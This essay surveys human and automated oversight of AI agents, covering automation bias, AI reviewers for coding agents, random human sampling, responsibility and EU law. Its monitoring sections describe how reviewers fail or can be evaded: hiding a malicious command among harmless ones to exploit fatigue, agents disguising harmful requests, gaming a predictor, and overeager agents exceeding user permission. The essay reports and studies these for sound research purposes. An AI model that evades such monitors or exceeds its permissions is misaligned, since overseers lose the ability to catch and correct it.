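An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need an emergency stop, while an admissions officer may only need to be free to ignore the software's advice.

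Sterz and colleagues also define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This formula depends on their definition, which doesn't include the ability to act on moral reasons. Philosophers who think responsibility requires that ability could accept the four conditions as an account of effective oversight and still reject the formula, because something might meet all four without being morally responsible.

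### Actuators, sensors and rules

The conditions are described in mental terms, but each can also be read mechanically. Causal power becomes an actuator, a part that acts on the system. Epistemic access becomes a sensor for the right variable. Self-control becomes always giving the prescribed response to a given signal. Fitting intentions become a decision rule that matches the aim. The table applies these readings to a fuse, a proof checker, a language model that judges an agent's actions, and an official at the end of a long day of approving requests.

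| Supervisor | Actuator | Sensor | Reliable execution | Rule that matches the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Breaks the circuit | Detects current, but not a worn bearing | Yes | Only for excess current, and only if someone chose the right rating |
| Proof checker | None of its own | Reads the whole proof | Yes, apart from rare bugs | Only if the formal statement is right |
| Learned judge | Blocks an action, if the software around it allows this | Reads whatever records it receives | Doesn't tire, but misleading text can sway it | Approximately |
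| Tired official | Can refuse a request | Has the file, but may not read it | No | Yes, she wants to prevent harm |

The conditions, as Sterz and colleagues wrote them, fit only the official, since a fuse has no knowledge and can't choose not to melt. But she is the least reliable of the four that evening. Her good intentions don't help if she approves a request without reading it, while the fuse needs no knowledge to break the circuit.

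One part of an oversight arrangement can supply a capability that another part lacks. A proof checker, for example, becomes a supervisor once someone sets up the company's systems to refuse any code without a valid proof. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue for a similar division of work among people. After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they concluded that the companies that build and deploy agents should take on part of the oversight instead of leaving it all to each user. They list the requirements for oversight as knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention.

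The condition of fitting intentions loses the most when read mechanically. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from the philosophy of human control that helps show why. A system *tracks* a reason if changing the reason would change its behaviour. A self-driving car may track the reason to brake for a pedestrian but not the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Suppose a hospital starts using a motor to pump blood, so that stopping it becomes more dangerous than letting it overheat. An official who learns this will stop cutting the current, but the fuse will still melt, because its rule matches the aim somebody had when they installed it.

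A learned judge falls between them. If its instructions forbid publishing customer data, it can apply them to a website nobody listed. But it may misread the instructions, and it can get an explanation of their purpose only if someone has given it a way to request one.

Both human and machine supervisors can be attacked. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could undermine each of the four conditions in a person. For example, the attacker could threaten the overseer, which takes away her self-control, or could get hired as the overseer. A fuse can't be threatened, but anyone with access to the fuse box can remove its protection by replacing it with a nail.

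### Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervised autopilots and industrial robots, and divided their job into five functions. In the software example, the engineer *plans* when she decides what to build and which risks matter. She *teaches* by writing instructions and tests, *monitors* the agent while it works, and *intervenes* by correcting or stopping it. Afterwards she *learns* what to do differently. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) explains that these functions form two loops. An intervention may send the supervisor back to teaching, and what she learns goes into her next plan.

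Machines have long done some of the monitoring and intervening. A fuse does both, and language models now do more of this work. Teaching is partly automatic too, because developers save the guidance they keep repeating in files that the agent reads every time. Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers, then examined public Reddit discussions, and found that developers hand some supervisory work to other agents and focus on planning. Learning can also be automatic. Overman and Bayati's system becomes more cautious after each harmful action, although it depends on someone recognising the harm.

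Deciding what the work is for, and recognising a new kind of failure as a failure, still depend mostly on people. Baum and colleagues think human effort should shift towards these tasks. Monitoring is the hardest of the five functions to keep up, because attention drifts, and approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They give the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Instead of reading them all, she sets rules and values in advance, along with conditions for when the agent should consult her. Later she inspects what happened and revises the rules.

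Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand and planned with their agents, but also monitored them and reviewed their work. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct, so whether they accepted the code depended again on the measured objective rather than on their own judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems. In 74% of them, people did most of the evaluation of results, and in 68% the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

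### How well people do the job

Psychologists have long known that people supervise reliable machines badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information and weighing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts two findings. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues found that people in a flying task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The bias is especially likely when a system is usually right, because people then have good reason to attend to something else.

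Policymakers nevertheless kept relying on human overseers. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies from around the world that called for human involvement in automated decisions. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can therefore make flawed software look legitimate. He proposed requiring institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Green wrote before today's agents existed, but newer experiments mostly support his doubts.

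In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

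Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through hardly changed their confidence, although they did better in the second half. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

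A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

An employer can't easily see this alertness. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish success from failure. When people fixed a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, presumably reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. A company that measured its reviewers by their activity might reward the wrong ones.

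A larger test produced worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

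Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding a real database might read more carefully. Real users approve 97% of requests, but that alone is weak evidence of careless reading, because most requests are harmless. Stronger evidence is that nearly half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that in effect lets almost any command run without asking them.

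Because of this kind of fatigue, reviewing more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. When a program sent this reviewer all of an agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

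The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and no real people took part. The simulated reviewer also starts out more accurate than Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangers even at the start. But this kind of fatigue is plausible, and an attacker could exploit it. If an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones, and a program sends most of the harmless ones for review, the malicious action gets past Turan's simulated reviewer 40% of the time.

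Checking everything is also unpleasant. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of experts to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes and focus on borderline cases. Frustration matters because an overseer who sees no point in the work may stop wanting to do it well, and so no longer meet the fourth condition.

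### When people catch errors

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. We can't infer from one famous success how often people succeed, but Petrov had two advantages that a person approving her fiftieth command usually lacks. He gave the alarm his full attention, and he had evidence from outside the system he was judging.

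Expertise and a stake in the task also help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, a 2025 review of this research, found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks like their own. Five of the nine with it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the automation bias reported in the literature may therefore come from participants who had little reason to try.

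People also seem to pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and 3% of its requests to run a command. The two rates don't measure the same skill, since people have many reasons to prefer a different plan. But they fit Baum and colleagues' advice to put human effort into planning.

When a person has to monitor an agent, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the agent's output. Missing them is direct evidence that the overseer's judgement has declined. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill they need to judge the agent's output.

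### AI models that review AI agents

Because people approve so much without reading it, companies have started to use language models as reviewers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Low-risk steps, such as reading files, skip the review. For the rest, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If the filter would block an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

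The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the commands. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which may contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can act without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer method for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

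Both companies have published error rates. "Overeager" actions are ones where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed.

| Source | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 ordinary actions | Blocked 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Missed 11% |
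| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Approved 99.1% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is probably the most realistic, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would block about eight dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. Claude Code therefore tells the agent to look for a safer way instead of stopping the whole job, and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

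In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In terms of the four conditions, the reviewer could block the action and had detected the danger, but its decision rule didn't match what the user wanted.

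Adding a person to such a reviewer may help less than expected. In the test with 1,053 planted commands, the AI reviewer missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the AI alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their catches had been unrelated to the AI's, so people and the model apparently tended to miss the same commands. A careful human reviewer would add more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

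These reviewers are weaker against an agent that is trying to deceive them. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with artificial cases. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against an agent that hides its intentions, because the agent could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Both companies also use their own models to review their own agents, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

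Models also review work after the fact. AI News reports that over about five months, OpenAI's monitoring system examined tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions and passed about 1,000 to people, so people saw at most one session in 10,000. Many of the sessions passed on were deliberate tests. According to OpenAI, a model also reviews every proposed code change at the company. OpenAI let this reviewer miss somewhat more problems to reduce false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a tool that bothers them too often.

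### Asking a person only at random

In all these arrangements, people mostly see the cases that a model has flagged as suspicious. They don't see the actions it wrongly approved unless something goes visibly wrong. A *human in the counterfactual loop* is a halfway arrangement that avoids this. A program predicts what a person would say about each action if asked, and occasionally the person is actually asked.

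1. Before each action, the program draws a random number that selects the action with a small probability, say one in 100,000.
2. If it selects the action, the program sends the person the relevant information and asks for her verdict. She may take days to reply.
3. Whether or not it asks her, the program predicts what she would say and acts on the prediction immediately.
4. Her real answers show how accurate the predictions are, and help to train the program.

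If a company's agents take a million actions a day, the supervisor gets about ten questions a day and can spend half an hour on each. The program can therefore aim to predict her considered judgement instead of her first reaction, or could even predict the verdict of a committee that would need a week to meet. If something goes wrong, either the prediction was mistaken or she would have made the same mistake herself, and her real answers help show which.

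The arrangement needs a predictor that accurately matches her judgement, though it never has to judge better than she does. If she would find a flaw after half an hour with the code, the predictor has to find it too, or at least predict that she would. It therefore needs much of the understanding that oversight requires.

A program that predicts the official's answers should learn from cases she has considered carefully, and she needs enough of these cases to stay in practice. If the program learned from her ordinary approval clicks, it would learn to approve 97% of requests, as she does when tired.

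As in the protocols for checking long computations, the random choices must be unpredictable, here to both the predictor and the agent. Otherwise both could do well when someone was going to check and worse the rest of the time.

Like random audits, random questions seldom reveal rare mistakes. If the program wrongly approves one action in 10,000, it makes 100 mistakes a day, but she would see one only about once every 1,000 days. The company could ask her more often about actions that can't be undone, or where the program's confidence is low, while still sampling the rest at random.

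The agent can also exploit the predictor's errors. Her predicted approval becomes a measured objective like any other, so the agent gains by finding actions that the predictor wrongly predicts she would approve.

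## Whether responsibility, authority or law calls for a person

Even if a program predicted a careful supervisor's verdicts so accurately that asking her never improved a decision, many people would still want a person in charge. They might argue that someone has to answer for harm, that certain choices belong to particular people, or that the law requires a person. These arguments don't depend on people being good at oversight, so the poor record of tired reviewers doesn't refute them.

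### Someone has to answer for harm

The argument from responsibility has three premises.

1. When a supervised system does serious harm, someone must answer for it.
2. A mechanism can't answer for anything.
3. Whoever supervises the system must be the one who answers.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for what the machines do. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and could have known about. Suppose the software agent wipes a hospital's appointment records with a series of commands that nobody foresaw. The engineer didn't choose the commands, the company that trained the model had never heard of the hospital, and blaming the agent seems pointless.

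Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the harm to its victims, nobody who can explain it to the public, and nobody who feels obliged to prevent it. Punishing the engineer might fill the first gap but would leave the hospital without an explanation.

Some philosophers doubt that such gaps matter much. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake, and victims may care more about compensation, which an insurer can pay. Baum and colleagues draw on work by Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who would rather close a "control gap" by building systems whose risk is morally acceptable. Unlike an earthquake, though, an agent acts because someone decided to use it, usually for their own benefit. The hospital can reasonably ask that person why they thought the risk was acceptable, even if nobody turns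 out to be at fault.

A language model can readily explain its verdicts, sometimes correctly, but answering for harm also means owing the victim a justification, and perhaps an apology or a remedy if the justification fails. A log or a printed explanation can't have such obligations. If a future AI system could act on moral reasons, it might be able to answer in this sense. The argument would then support requiring a responsible supervisor, but not specifically a human one.

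The weakest premise in the argument from responsibility is that the supervisor must be the one held responsible. An electrician can be held responsible for a fuse she installed years ago, even though the fuse does all the supervising.

### Meaningful human control

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

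A landmine fails the tracking condition, even if its designer understands it perfectly, because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. An agent that did exactly what a hospital wanted would fail the tracing condition if nobody who built or ran it understood what else it might do. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it works.

A system's response to reasons does not by itself show who controls it. Veluwenkamp points out that some moral reasons apply to everyone. A car that brakes for a pedestrian responds to a reason everybody has, so its braking doesn't show whose car it is or who is responsible for it. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. The research-group leader whose agent handles her messages, for example, has a duty to supervise her own students, and the agent should respond to that duty because it is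 hers.

Such duties are easy to miss in single decisions. Suppose the agent declines students' meeting requests because they arrive at short notice and journalists and collaborators have already taken the slots. Each refusal is sensible, but by the end of the week the students have lost most of their supervision. The leader could have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern. This is one reason Baum and colleagues want her to set the rules beforehand and inspect what the agent did over a longer period.

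### Answering without being at fault

In this arrangement, the leader has a duty of *strict moral answerability*, which Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, developed in 2024. She is answerable if others are entitled to demand her reasons. The students have this right because her rules should have protected their interests, and they keep it even if she can't reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting.

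Blame comes later, if at all. She might justify the refusals by showing that the meetings she kept were more urgent. She might offer an excuse, conceding that her rules should have protected the students but explaining why she couldn't reasonably have seen the problem. She might also show that the harm was outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If she can't give any of these replies, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise.

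"Strict" is a term from law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence. The leader must likewise answer for harm within her role even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the leader also had an earlier opportunity. She may have been unable to foresee that the agent would leak a confidential draft in a particular exchange, but she could foresee leaks in general and take precautions against them.

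This reply works well for familiar types of harm but less well for new ones, because almost any harm looks foreseeable when described broadly enough. "The software might hurt someone" is always a foreseeable risk, but it is too vague to guide the choice of precautions. How much the leader must answer for therefore depends heavily on how narrowly her role defines the harms she has to prevent.

If her rules clearly forbid sharing drafts and the software ignores them, the provider must answer too. Baum and colleagues argue that this doesn't make her less responsible, because responsibility "is not a pie". Both parties owe the victim a full answer, but that doesn't settle who should answer first or who should pay.

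Strict answerability fills the gap without requiring the person who answers to watch every action, but she must have a genuine opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues apply their account only to individual people and leave institutions for later work, so it doesn't establish that only a human being could have this role.

### Supervisors who only absorb blame

Making a person the supervisor can also hide who is responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The supervisor takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

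In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software never correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was in control. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

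Vasquez was careless and bears some responsibility. But Uber had much greater opportunities to prevent the crash, since it chose the software, the braking arrangements and the driver's working conditions. Her presence in the car would have satisfied a rule that a human must supervise. A better rule would also hold accountable the people who could have changed those choices.

### Companies and agencies as supervisors

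Institutions often choose the oversight arrangements. Central banks supervise other banks, and aviation authorities supervise airlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, gives the EU's AI Office similar powers over systems within its remit, including inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that an organisation can itself be responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can judge the options and controls which it takes.

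An institution still acts through people, and it can spread a decision so widely that nobody feels responsible for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this as the "many hands" problem. One company trains the model, another builds an agent around it, and a third uses the agent, perhaps with tools from a fourth. Each may know too little about the others' work to explain a failure.

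British financial regulation deals with a similar problem by requiring banks to name a senior manager for each important area. The bank remains responsible, but when something fails in that area, regulators can ask the manager what steps she took to prevent it. This is a good reason to have identifiable people within a supervising institution, but a much weaker reason to stop the institution from supervising or from using a mechanism to do so.

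### Who is entitled to decide

Suppose the software agent can install an urgent security patch only by taking the customer database offline for an hour. Even if a program could predict perfectly how many customers would lose access and how likely a break-in would be without the patch, someone would still have to decide whether the protection was worth the inconvenience.

In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) argues that the people who answer for a project's costs, risks and obligations should make such a decision, even if an agent predicts the consequences better than any engineer. Gholinejad calls this an opinion, but political philosophers have defended the underlying idea. David Estlund replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and warns against assuming that expertise gives someone authority.

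The argument needs three premises: that oversight involves trade-offs between people's interests, that particular people are entitled to make them, and that predictive skill doesn't confer this entitlement. Few would deny the first, but the other two are more controversial. According to Joseph Raz's theory of authority, someone can have legitimate authority over others if they would act better by following her directions than by relying on their own judgement. A sufficiently good program might meet that standard. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. People may reasonably think this exception covers choosing a career or a government, but it less plausibly covers choosing when to install a software patch.

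Even if competence doesn't give someone authority, being human doesn't either. A passer-by has no right to take the database offline, and the engineer may have none if the customers' contracts promise uninterrupted access. The authority to decide may well belong to the company's board or a public agency. On this argument, then, a supervisor needs the right connection to the decision, which a randomly chosen human would lack.

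Those entitled to decide can also decide in advance. When a parliament links pensions to prices, a formula determines how much taxpayers will pay each year. The authority is still parliament's, because parliament made the trade-off and can change it. The owners of the database could likewise adopt a rule that urgent patches go in at night whenever fewer than 500 customers are online. A script can then apply that rule without a person approving each patch.

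Gholinejad uses a simple model to argue that people should concentrate on such decisions instead of reading every change. Suppose, for illustration, that each change relies on five facts about the project, each with a 5% chance of being out of date, and that reviewers catch 80% of the affected changes they read. If agents make 100 changes a day and people read them all, four or five changes that rely on outdated facts get through. If agents make 1,000 changes and people can still read only 100, about 208 get through. Gholinejad proposes that people maintain a much shorter record of decisions and that mechanical checks compare every change with it.

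The difficulty is recognising a trade-off that nobody has made yet. If a hospital's patients are relying on the database at night, the owners' rule may lead to a decision that the owners would never have approved. The mechanism then has to detect the conflict and refer the decision to the owners, which may take considerable understanding.

### What the legal texts require

The legal argument is the simplest, because if the law requires a human supervisor, those it covers must provide one. How much this settles depends on the law's exact wording. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated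 decisions about people.

| Text | What it requires of a human being |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Natural persons must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use |
| AI Act, Article 14, on remote identification by face or other bodily features | At least two competent natural persons must separately confirm a match before the user acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities |
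| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on someone must not rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |

Article 14 mainly addresses providers, who must design their systems to make oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each result, except in remote identification.

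The amending regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit how Article 14 applies to certain products if other safety laws protect people equally well.

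Many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The engineer's company could probably let a program supervise an ordinary coding agent without breaking either article.

Article 22 of the GDPR is already in force. Baum and Laux note that many people read it as requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene or stop the system. European data-protection authorities add that a token signature isn't enough under Article 22, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Where a contract or consent permits full automation, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

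Adding a clerk at the end of an automated process doesn't always avoid Article 22. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses that Article 14 also requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. That ability is hard to verify, while regulators can more easily see whether a company has appointed and trained someone. Langer and colleagues note that an auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that there is a stop button, but finding out whether an overseer would press it in time requires an experiment with realistic failures. Such experiments are expensive, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank.

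A company must obey these laws even if it thinks a machine would do better. But the laws are poor evidence that oversight itself requires a human. Legislators may have chosen human overseers because of the arguments from responsibility and authority, in which case the requirement is only as well founded as those arguments.

### Human control after the Shenzhen talks

Governments have also made looser commitments about military AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Describing their agreement the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

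These descriptions differ a great deal. If a general launched an operation and an AI system then chose all the targets, the operation would satisfy the second description but not the first. Neither specifies what "involved" means, so the general might have an hour to examine the evidence or a few seconds to press a button.

The Chinese account was even more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Either a programmer who set limits in advance or an officer who approved every strike might satisfy that wording.

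An earlier statement was narrower and clearer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House account of a 2024 meeting, in which both leaders affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers one decision and requires human control rather than just involvement, but it also doesn't specify how much time and information the person must have.

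### Why a supervisor perhaps shouldn't be a person

None of these arguments requires a supervisor that can suffer. Human supervisors can suffer, but they already exist and can resign. If engineers built a supervisor that was a moral patient, they might wrong it by running it without rest, copying it or deleting it at the end of a shift. Rewinding an AI system between questions makes it a better witness, but would also erase whatever it had experienced since the last save.

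Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, raised a related problem in his 2008 essay "Nonperson Predicates". An AI system that wants to predict people will build models of them, and a model that is detailed enough might itself be a person. The system might run thousands of these models and delete those that predicted badly.

Yudkowsky proposed looking for a *nonperson predicate*, a test that sorts computations into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It must never clear a computation that is a person, but it may return "don't know" for many that aren't. A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless. A better one might clear pocket calculators and weather simulations. The hard part is clearing models that predict people well without ever clearing a person. A supervisor that approves only programs with a proof of safety has a similar task.

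In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that happens inside a computer. In one of his examples, an AI creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once they are no longer useful. A supervisor that checked only the AI's outward actions would not detect this harm.

This worry applies to a program that predicts a supervisor's considered verdict on each of a million actions a day. If the program simulated her in enough detail to reproduce half an hour of thought about each action, it would simulate 500,000 hours of thought, or about 57 years, every day. If the simulations were conscious, the program would create and end a million short lives a day to spare the supervisor tedious work.

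One reply is that simulations can't be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. If he was right, there is no problem. But philosophers still disagree, and there could be so many victims that even a small chance he was wrong could matter.

A more practical reply is that predicting someone rarely requires simulating her. A shop can predict that most customers will refuse a higher price without modelling their thoughts, and a program can learn that an engineer always rejects commands that delete tests. This reply is convincing for routine verdicts, but less so for unusual cases where a person's considered judgement would be most valuable, because predicting it may require reproducing much of her reasoning.

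Designing a supervisor to enjoy its work and agree to the copying and deletion could produce a being that values itself too little, which the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to. Its consent would also mean much less if the people who benefit from that consent had built in the desire to give it. Schwitzgebel and Garza also advise against creating systems whose moral status is unclear, since people would risk either mistreating them or making sacrifices for things that feel nothing.

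Moral status would also make an artificial supervisor harder to control. If deleting it were wrong, people would have a reason not to switch it off even when it made mistakes. In another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the first superintelligence shouldn't be a person, partly because people couldn't undo creating one. A test runner or proof checker avoids these problems, since hardly anyone thinks either has welfare. Whether a large language model has welfare is less certain, which is a reason to prefer a simpler mechanism where one would work.

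### Letting a mechanism supervise and a person answer

These arguments suggest dividing the job between a program and a person. Suppose the engineer's company uses a program to check every command its agents issue. A manager chose the program and set its rules. She can change the rules or shut the agents down, and she answers for the results. The arrangement has to handle harm, unfamiliar trade-offs and the law.

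Suppose first that the program lets an agent wipe the hospital's appointment records. The hospital knows whom to ask, and the manager can explain which kinds of deletion she tested and why she thought the remaining risk was acceptable. She had a real opportunity to take precautions, so strict answerability applies even if she made no mistake. If the company had instead appointed her after buying the program and given her no power to change it, she would be a crumple zone, and the directors who made those choices should be answerable.

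She also needs the right records. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a log that shows only what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it can't establish whether a human could have intervened. That also requires a record of who had the authority to override the agent at that moment and how much time they had. Even a detailed command log may not contain this information.

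Answering requests for an explanation also takes time. If the manager received ten a day and each took two hours, she would have 20 hours of work a day. She would need a team, or the company would have to run fewer agents. She must also be free to refuse to run them at all. Baum and colleagues conclude that if nobody can oversee a high-risk agent properly with current technology, its owners should wait before running it.

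Unfamiliar trade-offs are harder. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to restore its old appointment records, which include some that patients had asked to have deleted. If the manager's rules don't cover this conflict, the program should pause and refer the decision to someone entitled to make it. It can do this only if it recognises the conflict, so this division of work requires either a program that understands enough to notice such cases or rules so cautious that they also stop many harmless actions.

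The arrangement could be lawful for an ordinary coding agent. If the company used a high-risk system to screen job applicants, natural persons would also have to be able to understand, override and stop it. Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules beforehand is compatible with Article 14 if people inspect the results and the system calls them in under conditions fixed in advance. They leave open whether a company that writes such rules might modify a system enough to take on the provider's legal duties as well.

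The GDPR is harder to satisfy. If a program rejects an applicant without human involvement, the manager who wrote its rules a month earlier has not taken part in that decision. Unless an exception applies, somebody has to consider the application before the rejection takes effect. A military commander who wrote the rules for an automated weapon a year before it fired might have a better claim to have been "involved", since Bessent's wording doesn't exclude writing the rules in advance.
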